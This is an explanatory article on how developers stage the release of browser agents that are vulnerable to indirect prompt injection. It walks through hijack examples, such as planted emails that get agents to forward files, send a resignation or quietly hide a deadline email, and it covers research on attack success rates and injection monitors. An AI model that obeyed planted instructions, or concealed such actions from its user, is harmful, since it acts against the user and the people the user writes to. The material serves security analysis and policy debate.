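# Limited releases of AI agents that are vulnerable to prompt injection: research previews, waitlists and paid or opt-in tiers

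## How web pages and emails can hijack an agent, and what a limited release limits

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user, often inside accounts where the user is already signed in. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document, can plant instructions there without having access to the agent itself. The agent sometimes follows those instructions against its user's wishes. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

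No developer claims to have solved the problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as far from solved, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. Developers have still released browser agents, often starting with a limited release, meaning one that restricts who can use the product. "Research preview" is a common label for a product that a developer releases early, with stated flaws, partly to learn from its use.

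People disagree about what a limited release achieves. It may spare most of the public from harm while the developer collects data on attacks, or it may mainly put the risk on the first users and the people who write to them while everyone else gets used to the product. Judging between these views requires knowing fairly precisely how a hijack happens and which part of it a limited release can affect.

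### One email, step by step

In a simple example from OpenAI, a user asks the agent to go through their unread emails and summarize the key points. As the agent reads the emails, their text enters the model's context window, the running text from which the model produces its next output. That window already holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's request.

One of the emails is from an attacker and contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the model follows them, it outputs a command to the mail tool instead of the next line of the summary. The mail service carries out the command because it comes from the user's own signed-in session. The agent can then finish the summary.

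This example is hypothetical, but OpenAI also built an automated attacker that produced a working hijack of the company's agent. In that demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent finds a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

A user would hear about a resignation fairly soon, but other hijacks are harder to notice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition to hijack agents. For most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of a summary that otherwise looks ordinary. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated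 for people to check in practice.

A hijacked agent can also harm people who never chose to use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested whether planted instructions could make an agent send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user had a meeting with. The agent frequently went along with this and the other new tasks in the set, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

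### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. He classes the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone can trick into using privileges they lack,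 and adds that it is "inherently confusable".

Developers label each stretch of text with its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model to give the user's text more authority than a tool's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels determine how the model represents the text internally. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on identical passages under different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabeled real users' messages as tool output. If the label determined the model's internal representation, the probe should have identified the messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, it put the probability of user text at 76–88%.

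So the models relied mostly on how the text sounded, which an attacker controls, and much less on the developer's label. The probe's reading also predicted whether an attack would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Applying the finding to the strongest commercial agents is therefore an extrapolation, though a plausible one, since those agents can still be hijacked by injections.

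Developers train models on examples of planted instructions, and the models get better at ignoring them, though not reliably. Ye and colleagues think this improvement is mostly memorization of known attacks, which would help only until an attacker finds a new form. Even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from data would still be vulnerable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do harm without containing any instruction the agent follows, by ending up in the details of an action the user asked for. For example, an agent could copy a false account number into a payment the user requested.

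The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on which sites the browser is signed in to. A website recognizes a signed-in browser but generally cannot tell whether the user or the agent clicked. Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. But an agent has to work across sites to be useful. It may, for example, collect ingredients from a recipe site and then fill a shopping cart on a different site. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that a hijacked agent with no restrictions bypasses the isolation between sites, and that the impact can be severe when the browser is signed in to them. Earlier attack research had mostly looked at single pages; *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tests whether planted text can make an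 agent carry data from one site to another.

OpenAI advises users to run the agent signed out whenever the task allows. Users can follow this advice when the agent is comparing prices, but not when it is working in their inbox, which requires it to be signed in.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure of how easily attackers can hijack an agent is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants:

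attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

The figure depends heavily on which attacks the tester uses. In a fixed test, the tester runs a set of existing injections as written. Many of them will be old or aimed at another model, and the developer may have trained the agent on similar ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how an attempt failed, revises it and tries again.

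Agents that look safe against a fixed set of prompt injections can fail often when an attacker can revise the injections and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, started with injections taken mostly from live websites. Without revision, these succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 attempts and revision between them, they succeeded on 30.66–95.41%.

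Some of that jump may come from persistence alone. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. But real attempts are not independent. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times without changing them, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have raised it to almost 100%. Some tasks evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them. For those, an attacker needs a different attack, which they can develop by adapting the ones that failed.

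Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only the adaptive figure shows whether a defense is robust, since in security one assumes an opponent who knows the defense and has resources to attack it. They broke 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This seems the right standard for claims of robustness, but the adaptive figure isn't a forecast of what happens to ordinary users. Dziemian and colleagues call the success rates in the competition they describe an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do, because attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

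Attack success rates also depend on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In that competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). The rate per attempt is more relevant to an attacker who sends one email to a million inboxes, and the rate per scenario to one who keeps trying against a single target. Rates also vary with the definition of success. In the adaptive test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed on 81% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to change its answer and on 29% where the attacker wanted it to change something in the user's files, messages or other data.

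### What each access gate restricts

An access gate is the rule that decides who gets in. A rough formula shows where a gate can act:

expected hijacks = users × tasks per user × encounter rate × attack success rate

The encounter rate is the share of an agent's real tasks in which it meets an injection aimed at it. As an invented example, if 1,000 users run 100 tasks each, one task in 10,000 meets an injection, and 1% of injections work, the expected number of hijacks is 0.1. With a million users, it is 100. Each user's chance of being hijacked is about one in 10,000 in both cases. Multiplying the expected number of hijacks by the average damage per hijack gives the expected harm.

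A developer that invites its testers controls both how many people use the agent and who they are. It can choose security researchers, or its own staff working in dummy accounts that hold nothing worth stealing. But these testers won't use the agent the way later customers will, so a test without incidents is weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

A waitlist limits how many people can use an agent at any one time, but only while the waitlist lasts. The developer admits applicants at its own pace and can stop if something goes wrong. Unless it selects among the applicants, it has little control over what kind of users it gets, and it ends up with those keen enough to sign up early.

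A subscription tier restricts access to people who pay, but it doesn't cap how many can. Their number depends on the price and on how many people already subscribe for other reasons. When Anthropic expanded its browser extension from a research preview to everyone on its Max plan, anyone willing to buy that plan could use the agent, including attackers. Paying for a plan also doesn't show that a user is cautious or skilled. Subscribers may, if anything, have more money in their accounts, which would raise the average damage.

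Limiting a release to certain countries reduces the number of users, but the developer learns almost nothing about them except where they are. The limit doesn't keep attackers out, because a planted email can come from anywhere. A hijacked agent may also write to people in countries where the product isn't on sale.

With an off-by-default setting, everyone may already have the product, but the agent runs only for those who switch it on. This limits use to people who chose it and lets the developer warn them when they do, though their number can still be very large. In a workplace, an administrator may make that choice for everyone else, in which case the setting restricts use even less than it appears to.

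A daily quota limits the number of tasks each user can run, but not the number of users. It is the only one of the six gates that directly lowers each user's exposure. In the formula above, halving the tasks halves the expected hijacks per person. A quota only helps users who would otherwise exceed it, so a cap of 40 tasks a day does nothing for somebody who runs five. The number of tasks is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because one long task can take an agent through more text written by strangers than a dozen short ones.

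Developers can combine these restrictions, and a paid tier with a quota in one country is stricter than any one of those limits alone. None of them changes how easily an attacker can hijack an agent once it has read the planted text, because the model is the same. They can make attacks harder to prepare, since an attacker without access can't test them against the product. This helps when only a small invited group has access, but hardly at all when an attacker can buy a subscription. Even with invited testers the protection is only partial, because attacks carry over between models. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked 44–81% of the time on the others.

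A limited release also restricts only who can use the agent, not whose emails reach a tester's inbox or who receives a phishing email if the agent is hijacked.

A limited release raises two questions. The first is whether it reduces total harm, both before and after access widens, given that the early users may have more to lose than average. The second is whether the remaining harm falls on people who can fairly bear it, since it can affect both users who read a warning and accepted the risk and people who only sent those users an email.

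## Which agents were released to whom in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Perplexity, Anthropic and Google all released browser agents in 2025 and 2026. Each started with paying subscribers, though Perplexity also admitted people from a waitlist. All four later let more people in, but they differed a lot in how fast they did so and in whether they explained the limit.

### OpenAI: Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas

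On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used its own browser, to US subscribers of the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. The company called it a research preview in *Introducing Operator* (2025) and said it was starting small to keep the rollout safe and to learn from users. It planned to extend access to its cheaper Plus plan and its plans for organizations "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale".

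Operator used a remote browser, separate from the user's own. When a site required a password or payment details, Operator was supposed to hand control to the user to enter them. OpenAI also trained it to ask for approval before sending an email or placing an order, and to decline banking transactions. On email and financial sites, the user had to supervise it closely.

In February 2025 OpenAI extended Operator to Pro subscribers in many other countries, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan and the UK. On July 17 it moved Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate Operator site would close within weeks. Users could then turn on the agent by choosing "agent mode" from a menu in an ordinary chat.

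On October 21, 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser for Mac with ChatGPT built in. The browser was free worldwide, although Enterprise and education customers needed an administrator to enable it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user, was "in preview" for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers only. Users on the free plan could ask ChatGPT about a page but couldn't have it act there.

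The agent in Atlas also worked in the user's own browser, with access to signed-in sites and browsing history, whereas Operator had used a separate browser. OpenAI set some fixed limits to compensate. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer, and it was meant to pause on certain sensitive sites unless the user was watching. Users could run it signed out, and parents could turn it off.

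OpenAI warned at launch that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post quoted in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025). He recommended signed-in use mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. He thought it riskier to tell the agent to go through one's email and do whatever was needed. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, tested whether the agent would pause on GitHub and an online banking site when he switched to another application. It carried on both times.

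On July 9, 2026, less than a year after releasing Atlas, OpenAI announced that it would retire the browser and that it would stop working on August 9. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Atlas is shutting down and it has some homework left* reports that OpenAI warned remaining users not to expect the security maintenance of a supported browser. The company had promised versions for Windows, iOS and Android but released Atlas only for the Mac, as Hawkins (2026) notes in *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. The retirement was part of a wider cut to side projects, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*.

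OpenAI kept the agent, and Hawkins lists three places where Atlas's functions went: a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a cloud browser for agents, and an extension that puts ChatGPT into Google Chrome, with support for other browsers to follow. OpenAI said in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it was building on what it had learned from Atlas. The new app supports downloads and account logins in agentic work, so at least one of the October 2025 limits, the ban on downloading files, no longer applies in the same form.

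On October 27, 2026, OpenAI added a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, read and send mail from an iCloud account, according to a news item that ran beside MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026).

### Perplexity: Comet

Perplexity went from a limited release to an open one faster than any of the others. In July 2025 it offered Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to subscribers of its $200-a-month tier and to people it invited from a waitlist. On October 2 it made Comet free for everyone, almost three weeks before OpenAI launched Atlas, whose agent mode was available only to paying customers.

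### Anthropic: Claude in Chrome and Cowork

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers access to Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read, click and navigate in the user's own browser. They all came from a waitlist for people on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*.

Anthropic gave more detailed reasons for limiting its release than the other developers did. In *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, it argued that internal testing cannot reproduce what people really ask for, which sites they visit and what malicious content they encounter. It wanted to find attacks that its own tests had missed and use them to train its models and the separate classifiers that screen for injections.

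Anthropic wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setup was not "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive". It advised them to start with sites they trusted and to keep the extension away from financial, legal and medical information. It had also blocked Claude from using sites for financial services, adult content and pirated content. Before widening access, Anthropic wanted to learn about more kinds of attack and to bring its measured attack success rates "much closer to zero".

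Anthropic quickly removed the cap on the number of users. Its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record an expansion to 10,000 Max subscribers on September 16, 2025. On September 29, 34 days after the launch, Anthropic admitted everyone still on the waitlist. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on November 24 and to all paying customers on December 18, now calling it a beta. Both times it cited its months of testing. In November it also published a separate account of its defenses and what it had learned from the pilot.

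As Anthropic gave more users access, it also expanded what Claude could do in the browser. The September 16 version could continue a long task after the user switched to another tab. Two weeks later Claude could work across several tabs at once, and Anthropic had taught it to navigate Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. In November users could schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out within agreed limits without asking again.

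Anthropic declared Claude in Chrome generally available on August 26, 2026, a year to the day after the pilot began. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) confirms the date. Every paid plan had had access since December, so the announcement mainly changed how closely users had to supervise the extension. Claude now approves its own actions by default when a classifier judges that they are safe and match the user's request, although users can switch this off. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic said that its improved defenses made it confident enough to take this step.

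@IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026) reports that users previously had to approve every action. That overstates the change, because the pilot already had an experimental autonomous mode and the November version let users approve a whole plan. On August 27, Anthropic's help center and the extension's Chrome store page still said "beta" despite the general release, as Diario TI found, and the safety guide still recommended avoiding sites with financial, medical or confidential information.

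Anthropic moved much faster with Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app that works on the user's files. It released a research preview to Max subscribers on January 12, 2026, and extended it to the cheaper Pro plan four days later, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. It made Cowork generally available on April 9. On March 23, it opened a second research preview, in which Claude operates the user's whole computer, to Pro and Max subscribers at the same time.

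Cowork has since gained its own browser for Pro, Max and Team customers. It is on by default and opens automatically when a task involves a website. It has the same safeguards as Claude in Chrome, which Anthropic acknowledges reduce the risk of prompt injection but can't eliminate it (*Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*). The two products have partly merged, as the panel that Claude in Chrome opens beside a web page now runs Cowork. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the rollout starts with Max and Team customers and reaches Pro customers over the following weeks.

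Anthropic still releases agents as "research previews", but to much larger groups than it did at first. Its August 2025 preview was open to 1,000 people. On October 21, 2026, it opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent", to users on its Pro and Max plans.

### Google: Chrome auto browse and Gemini Spark

In late January 2026, Google launched auto browse in Chrome, a browser that most people already had. The feature uses Google's Gemini model to carry out multi-step tasks across websites. Its design drew on Project Mariner, an earlier experimental agent, according to Jacobs in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*.

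Auto browse was "in preview" for US subscribers to the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. Știrile ProTV's *Google introduce introduce una dintre cele mai așteptate funcții în browser-ul Chrome* reports that these cost $20 and $250 a month. Parisa Tabriz, the vice president in charge of Chrome, announced the feature in *The new era of browsing*. She described safeguards, such as a pause for confirmation before a purchase or a social media post, but gave no reason for limiting the feature to US subscribers. With the user's permission, auto browse could sign in to sites through Google's password manager.

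Google was the only one of the four to publish a daily quota at launch. Jacobs reports that AI Pro subscribers could start 20 tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers 200. Chrome alerted users when the agent had finished or needed permission for something sensitive, so they didn't have to watch it work.

On August 18, 2026, Google brought Gemini in Chrome to Android phones in the US. Everyone got the assistant that summarizes pages and answers questions, but only AI Pro and Ultra subscribers got auto browse, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026).

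The agent became available in India in October, on desktop and Android at the same time, for the same two plans and with the same quotas. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chrome has about 89% of the Indian browser market, so most people there who want the agent need to subscribe but don't need to switch browsers.

On December 3, 2026, Google extended auto browse to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India. AI Plus is sold in more than 160 countries and territories, and Google hasn't said whether subscribers elsewhere will get the feature, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026). The plan costs $4.99 a month, according to *Google libera navegação automática do Chrome em plano mais barato do Gemini* (Fraga, 2026). The lowest price of access had therefore fallen by three quarters in ten months, though auto browse still required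 a subscription. (McNeal dates the Android release to May, three months before Sood's report of the US rollout.)

On July 30, 2026, Google connected Gemini Spark, an agent in its Gemini app, to Chrome, at first only in the US. With the user's permission, Spark can use signed-in accounts and saved passwords for tasks such as scheduling apartment viewings, but it hands the task back to the user for payments. On the same day, Google opened Spark to AI Pro subscribers in more than 160 additional countries, as Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*. Spark launched there without access to Chrome logins, which Google plans to add in more regions later.

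### Caps by number, by price and by setting

The table lists the main releases in order of date. A dash means that the developer's reason is not on record here.

| Date | Product | Access gate | Who got in | Stated reason | Next widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 23, 2025 | Operator | Price, country | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US | Start small for safety; learn from users | Feb 2025: Pro subscribers in many other countries |
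| July 2025 | Comet | Price, waitlist | Subscribers at $200 a month; invited people | — | Oct 2, 2025: free to all |
| Aug 26, 2025 | Claude in Chrome, pilot | Number, price | 1,000 Max subscribers | Find attacks that internal tests miss | Sept 16: 10,000 users; Sept 29: rest of waitlist |
| Oct 21, 2025 | Atlas, agent mode | Price | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers | Early product that may make mistakes | Retired Aug 9, 2026; functions move to ChatGPT app and Chrome extension |
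| Nov 24, 2025 | Claude in Chrome, beta | Price | All Max subscribers | Three months of testing done | Dec 18, 2025: all paid plans |
| Jan 2026 | Chrome auto browse | Price, country, quota | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US | — | Aug 18, 2026: Android; Oct 2026: India |
| July 30, 2026 | Gemini Spark in Chrome | Country, setting | Spark users in the US who give permission | — | More regions planned, no date |
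| Aug 26, 2026 | Claude in Chrome, general availability | Price | All paid plans, as before | Better defenses | — |
| Dec 3, 2026 | Chrome auto browse | Price, country | AI Plus subscribers in the US and India | — | — |

Claude in Chrome is the only product in the table with a published user cap, which Anthropic kept at 1,000 for three weeks. Perplexity's waitlist also let the company control how many people it admitted, but only until October 2025.

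Price was by far the most common restriction. Nearly every release in the table required payment at first, and this was usually the last restriction to remain. Comet is the exception, because Perplexity later made it free. Google's $250 plan excludes more people than the $20 plan, but each subscriber can run ten times as many tasks.

Settings restricted access mostly in workplaces. Claude in Chrome is off by default for Enterprise customers, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* adds that an account owner must turn on the new Cowork panel. Administrators can also limit the extension to approved websites. The strictest setting applies to email. According to Anthropic, Claude has been able to send mail through Microsoft 365 since July 2026, but only after an administrator of the customer's Microsoft account consents to the new permissions and an administrator enables them for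 the organization in Claude.

For individual subscribers, by contrast, such features are mostly on by default. Cowork's browser and automatic approval in Claude in Chrome are both on unless the user turns them off. Spark, however, needs the user's permission to use saved passwords.

Anyone can download some browser agents, and their developers have no waitlist or subscription to slow their spread. Știrile ProTV mentions one, BrowserOS, an open-source browser that runs agents on the user's own computer with the user's own API key for a model.

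## The case for starting with a small group of users

Developers who start small argue that they can't find every weakness in the laboratory, so at some point real people have to use the agent. They think it is better to begin with a few users who know the risk, watch closely, and fix what goes wrong before letting more people in. They also argue that holding the agent back until it is safe wouldn't protect the public much, because competitors would release theirs anyway.

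This argument is spread across several documents, mostly by Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has said less, but when it introduced Project Mariner, the prototype behind auto browse, it described "an exploratory and gradual approach" that included working with trusted testers.

### From software updates to GPT-2

Software companies often send an update to a small share of their users first and withdraw it if something breaks. This works well for ordinary bugs. A fault that crashes one phone in a thousand will crash about 50 in a sample of 50,000, and about the same share of the rest. But attackers may ignore a product that has 1,000 users and target it once it has millions, so a trial with few attacks is weaker evidence of how a wider release will go.

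The best-known precedent in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It first released a 124-million-parameter version, then larger ones in May and August. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) defines this "staged release" as the gradual release of a family of models over time. OpenAI wanted to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage.

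In August 2019, OpenAI planned to release the full GPT-2 model within a few months, but said that malicious use of the latest released version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change the plan. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the full model could only delay access to this kind of model.

With GPT-2, OpenAI was worried about what the user would do. With a hijacked browser agent, the user is the victim, and the attacker is somebody else. Withholding GPT-2 kept a tool away from potential attackers, whereas limiting a browser agent mainly reduces the number of targets. (OpenAI did also worry about misuse by Operator's users, and trained it to refuse harmful tasks.)

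OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, letting anyone download the small model but giving only partners the largest. Developers release browser agents in stages mostly by audience, so even the first users get an agent that can do real damage. But developers can patch or switch off an agent that runs on their own servers, whereas OpenAI could not take back a model that people had downloaded.

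OpenAI now calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from their use and improving the safeguards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the initial withholding of GPT-2 as a product of an older view that called for treating current systems with far more caution than their power seemed to warrant. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, consistent with iterative deployment. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing systems unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The same concern applies to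 browser agents, because a staged release is cautious only if the developer is prepared to stop between stages.

### Laboratory tests miss real browsing

Before its pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. In one test, a malicious email got Claude to delete the user's emails without asking, and the new safeguards stopped that attack. But Anthropic could only test attacks it knew about or could invent, so it wanted a pilot with real users.

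OpenAI had a more specific reason to doubt its tests of Operator. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes two rounds of testing. In the first, staff from the company's safety, security and product teams attacked a version with no safeguards, under instructions to step in before it caused real harm. OpenAI then added some safeguards, and outside testers in twenty countries tried to get around them.

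Operator had access to the live internet, so OpenAI advised these outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm. They sometimes built mock websites, databases or emails to demonstrate an attack safely. OpenAI acknowledges that their findings "may not fully capture the worst-case real-world risks", and gives this as the reason for releasing Operator to a limited group first. The limitation seems hard to avoid, because showing that an agent leaks a file from a mock inbox reveals little about what would happen in an inbox with ten years of someone's real mail.

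In 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to its language models through an API, an interface for building applications on them. It later reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. That misuse came from people using the models, so it is only indirect evidence that developers may be surprised by how strangers attack an agent's users.

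If laboratory tests miss a lot, previews should turn up attacks that the developer's own testers had not found. Discovering new attacks during a preview isn't enough to show this, because the developer could have found them without any users. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI updated the agent in Atlas because of a new class of attacks that its internal automated attacker had found.

### A small group limits the damage

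If a serious fault is discovered while 1,000 people have access, attackers can have exploited it against at most 1,000 users. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI judged that moving Operator's abilities into ChatGPT raised the overall risk despite added safeguards, because the new agent had more tools and would reach more people. OpenAI also limited Pro subscribers to 400 messages a month and other paying users to 40, which reduced exposure, whether or not that was the purpose.

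A small release also limits the harm from mistakes the agent makes without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 typical tasks without safeguards, and it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that asking the user to confirm important actions cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

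Previews should have few incidents, so a developer could learn very little from a clean record about whether the agent was ready for millions of people. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 users met a total of ten injections. If attacks worked as often as they did in Anthropic's tests at launch, 11.2% of the time, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the ten succeeded (0.888¹⁰ ≈ 0.30).

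A good test of a limited release is whether developers find serious faults while the group of users is still small. If a fault first surfaces after everyone has access, the preview has only delayed the damage.

### Fewer users are easier to watch

For Operator, OpenAI built a monitor, a separate model that watches the screen and pauses the task if it suspects an injection. In a test on 77 injection attempts, it missed one. After one red-teaming session revealed new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's catch rate from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI planned to combine such automated checks with human review once Operator was in use.

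OpenAI made similar plans for Atlas. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had prioritized systems for quickly spotting and blocking attack campaigns. Willison, who is skeptical of browser agents in general, liked this part of the plan. He thought it should leave attackers little time to use a new method, although it would come too late for the users they reached first.

One reason to start with a small group of users is that people may be able to review all of the monitor's false alarms. Operator's monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, 1,000 users who each produced 500 screens a day would trigger about 1,700 false alarms daily, which a team of reviewers could perhaps get through. A million users would trigger about 1.7 million, and the developer would have to rely on software to sort them or look at only a sample.

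Once the developer understands an attack, however, it can update a monitor for a million users about as quickly as for 1,000. Having more users also helps it notice attacks. Willison liked OpenAI's plan because the company can watch its *entire* user base for new patterns. A group small enough for staff to study closely may meet very few attacks, such as the ten in the example above. So the case for a small group is stronger for investigating incidents than for detecting or patching them.

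What the developer learns also has to apply to the next stage. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. Anthropic added abilities to Claude in Chrome as it gave more people access, so some of what it learned from the first 1,000 users was about a more limited agent.

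If close monitoring works, fixes should come each time before access widens, and the developer should be able to say which problems it fixed. Anthropic made roughly this commitment when it said it wanted attack success rates much closer to zero before a wider release. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, it said that improvements in Claude's resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision.

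### Volunteers who know the risk should go first

Someone has to use the agent first, and it seems fairer to choose people who have read a warning and still want the product. They can also limit the damage from an attack by keeping the agent away from sensitive accounts, and they may notice and report odd behavior sooner than most people would. On this view, adults are entitled to take the risk of early access with their own accounts.

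Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case when the company launched ChatGPT agent, saying that it could not anticipate everything and needed a chance to study and improve the agent "in the wild". He said he would describe the agent to his own family as experimental, and wouldn't yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with much personal information. OpenAI would "warn users heavily" and leave them free to act carefully, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025).

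Anthropic gave its volunteers a good deal of information about the security risks. In his blog post *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to them. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of such a browser extension to be "fatally flawed".

Anthropic also called its testers "trusted users", but it announced no check on them beyond requiring a Max subscription, and it left applicants to judge whether their own setups were too sensitive.

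Protecting volunteers can also make it harder to learn from them. Anthropic wanted to see how people use the agent in authentic conditions, but it advised them to avoid sensitive sites. The more carefully testers follow this advice, the safer they are and the less typical their browsing is, so the more realistic data comes from testers who take the risks Anthropic asked them to avoid.

Knowing the risk may not keep people careful for long, either. Altman said he had decided not to give OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours because the agent seemed to behave reasonably, according to the AI news site The Decoder. He expected that other users were doing the same. If volunteers are the right people to go first, they should still be keeping their sensitive accounts away from the agent after months without a problem. A developer could check this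 by looking at which kinds of sites its testers let the agent use.

### Other developers will release agents anyway

Anthropic regards browser-using AI as inevitable because so much work happens in browsers. It thought the arrival of other companies' agents made safety work especially urgent, and it promised to share what it learned with developers who build browser agents on its models. If Anthropic had stayed out, people who wanted such an agent could have used Perplexity's Comet, which was already available when the pilot began. The browser company Brave had found a flaw in Comet and warned in its research that all AI browsers are vulnerable to attacks like indirect prompt injection, according to Fortune (2025).

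This is a reason to start early, but it supports a small release only in combination with the other points. It can also justify almost any release, since every developer can point to other developers. In February 2019, OpenAI recognized that others could reproduce GPT-2 but still withheld it to give people time to discuss the implications. That May, OpenAI cited the ability of many others to train a similar model as one reason for releasing a larger version.

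If early lessons from a pilot improve a developer's defenses, its agent should be better defended when it opens to the public than one that opened sooner. Comparing Claude in Chrome with Comet would be a first test, though the two also differ in their underlying models and in how much their developers spend on security. The argument also assumes that rivals would have released their agents just as soon without the pilot. If the pilot leads them to release sooner, it adds to the risk it was meant to reduce.

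## The case that limited release moves the risk and makes the product normal

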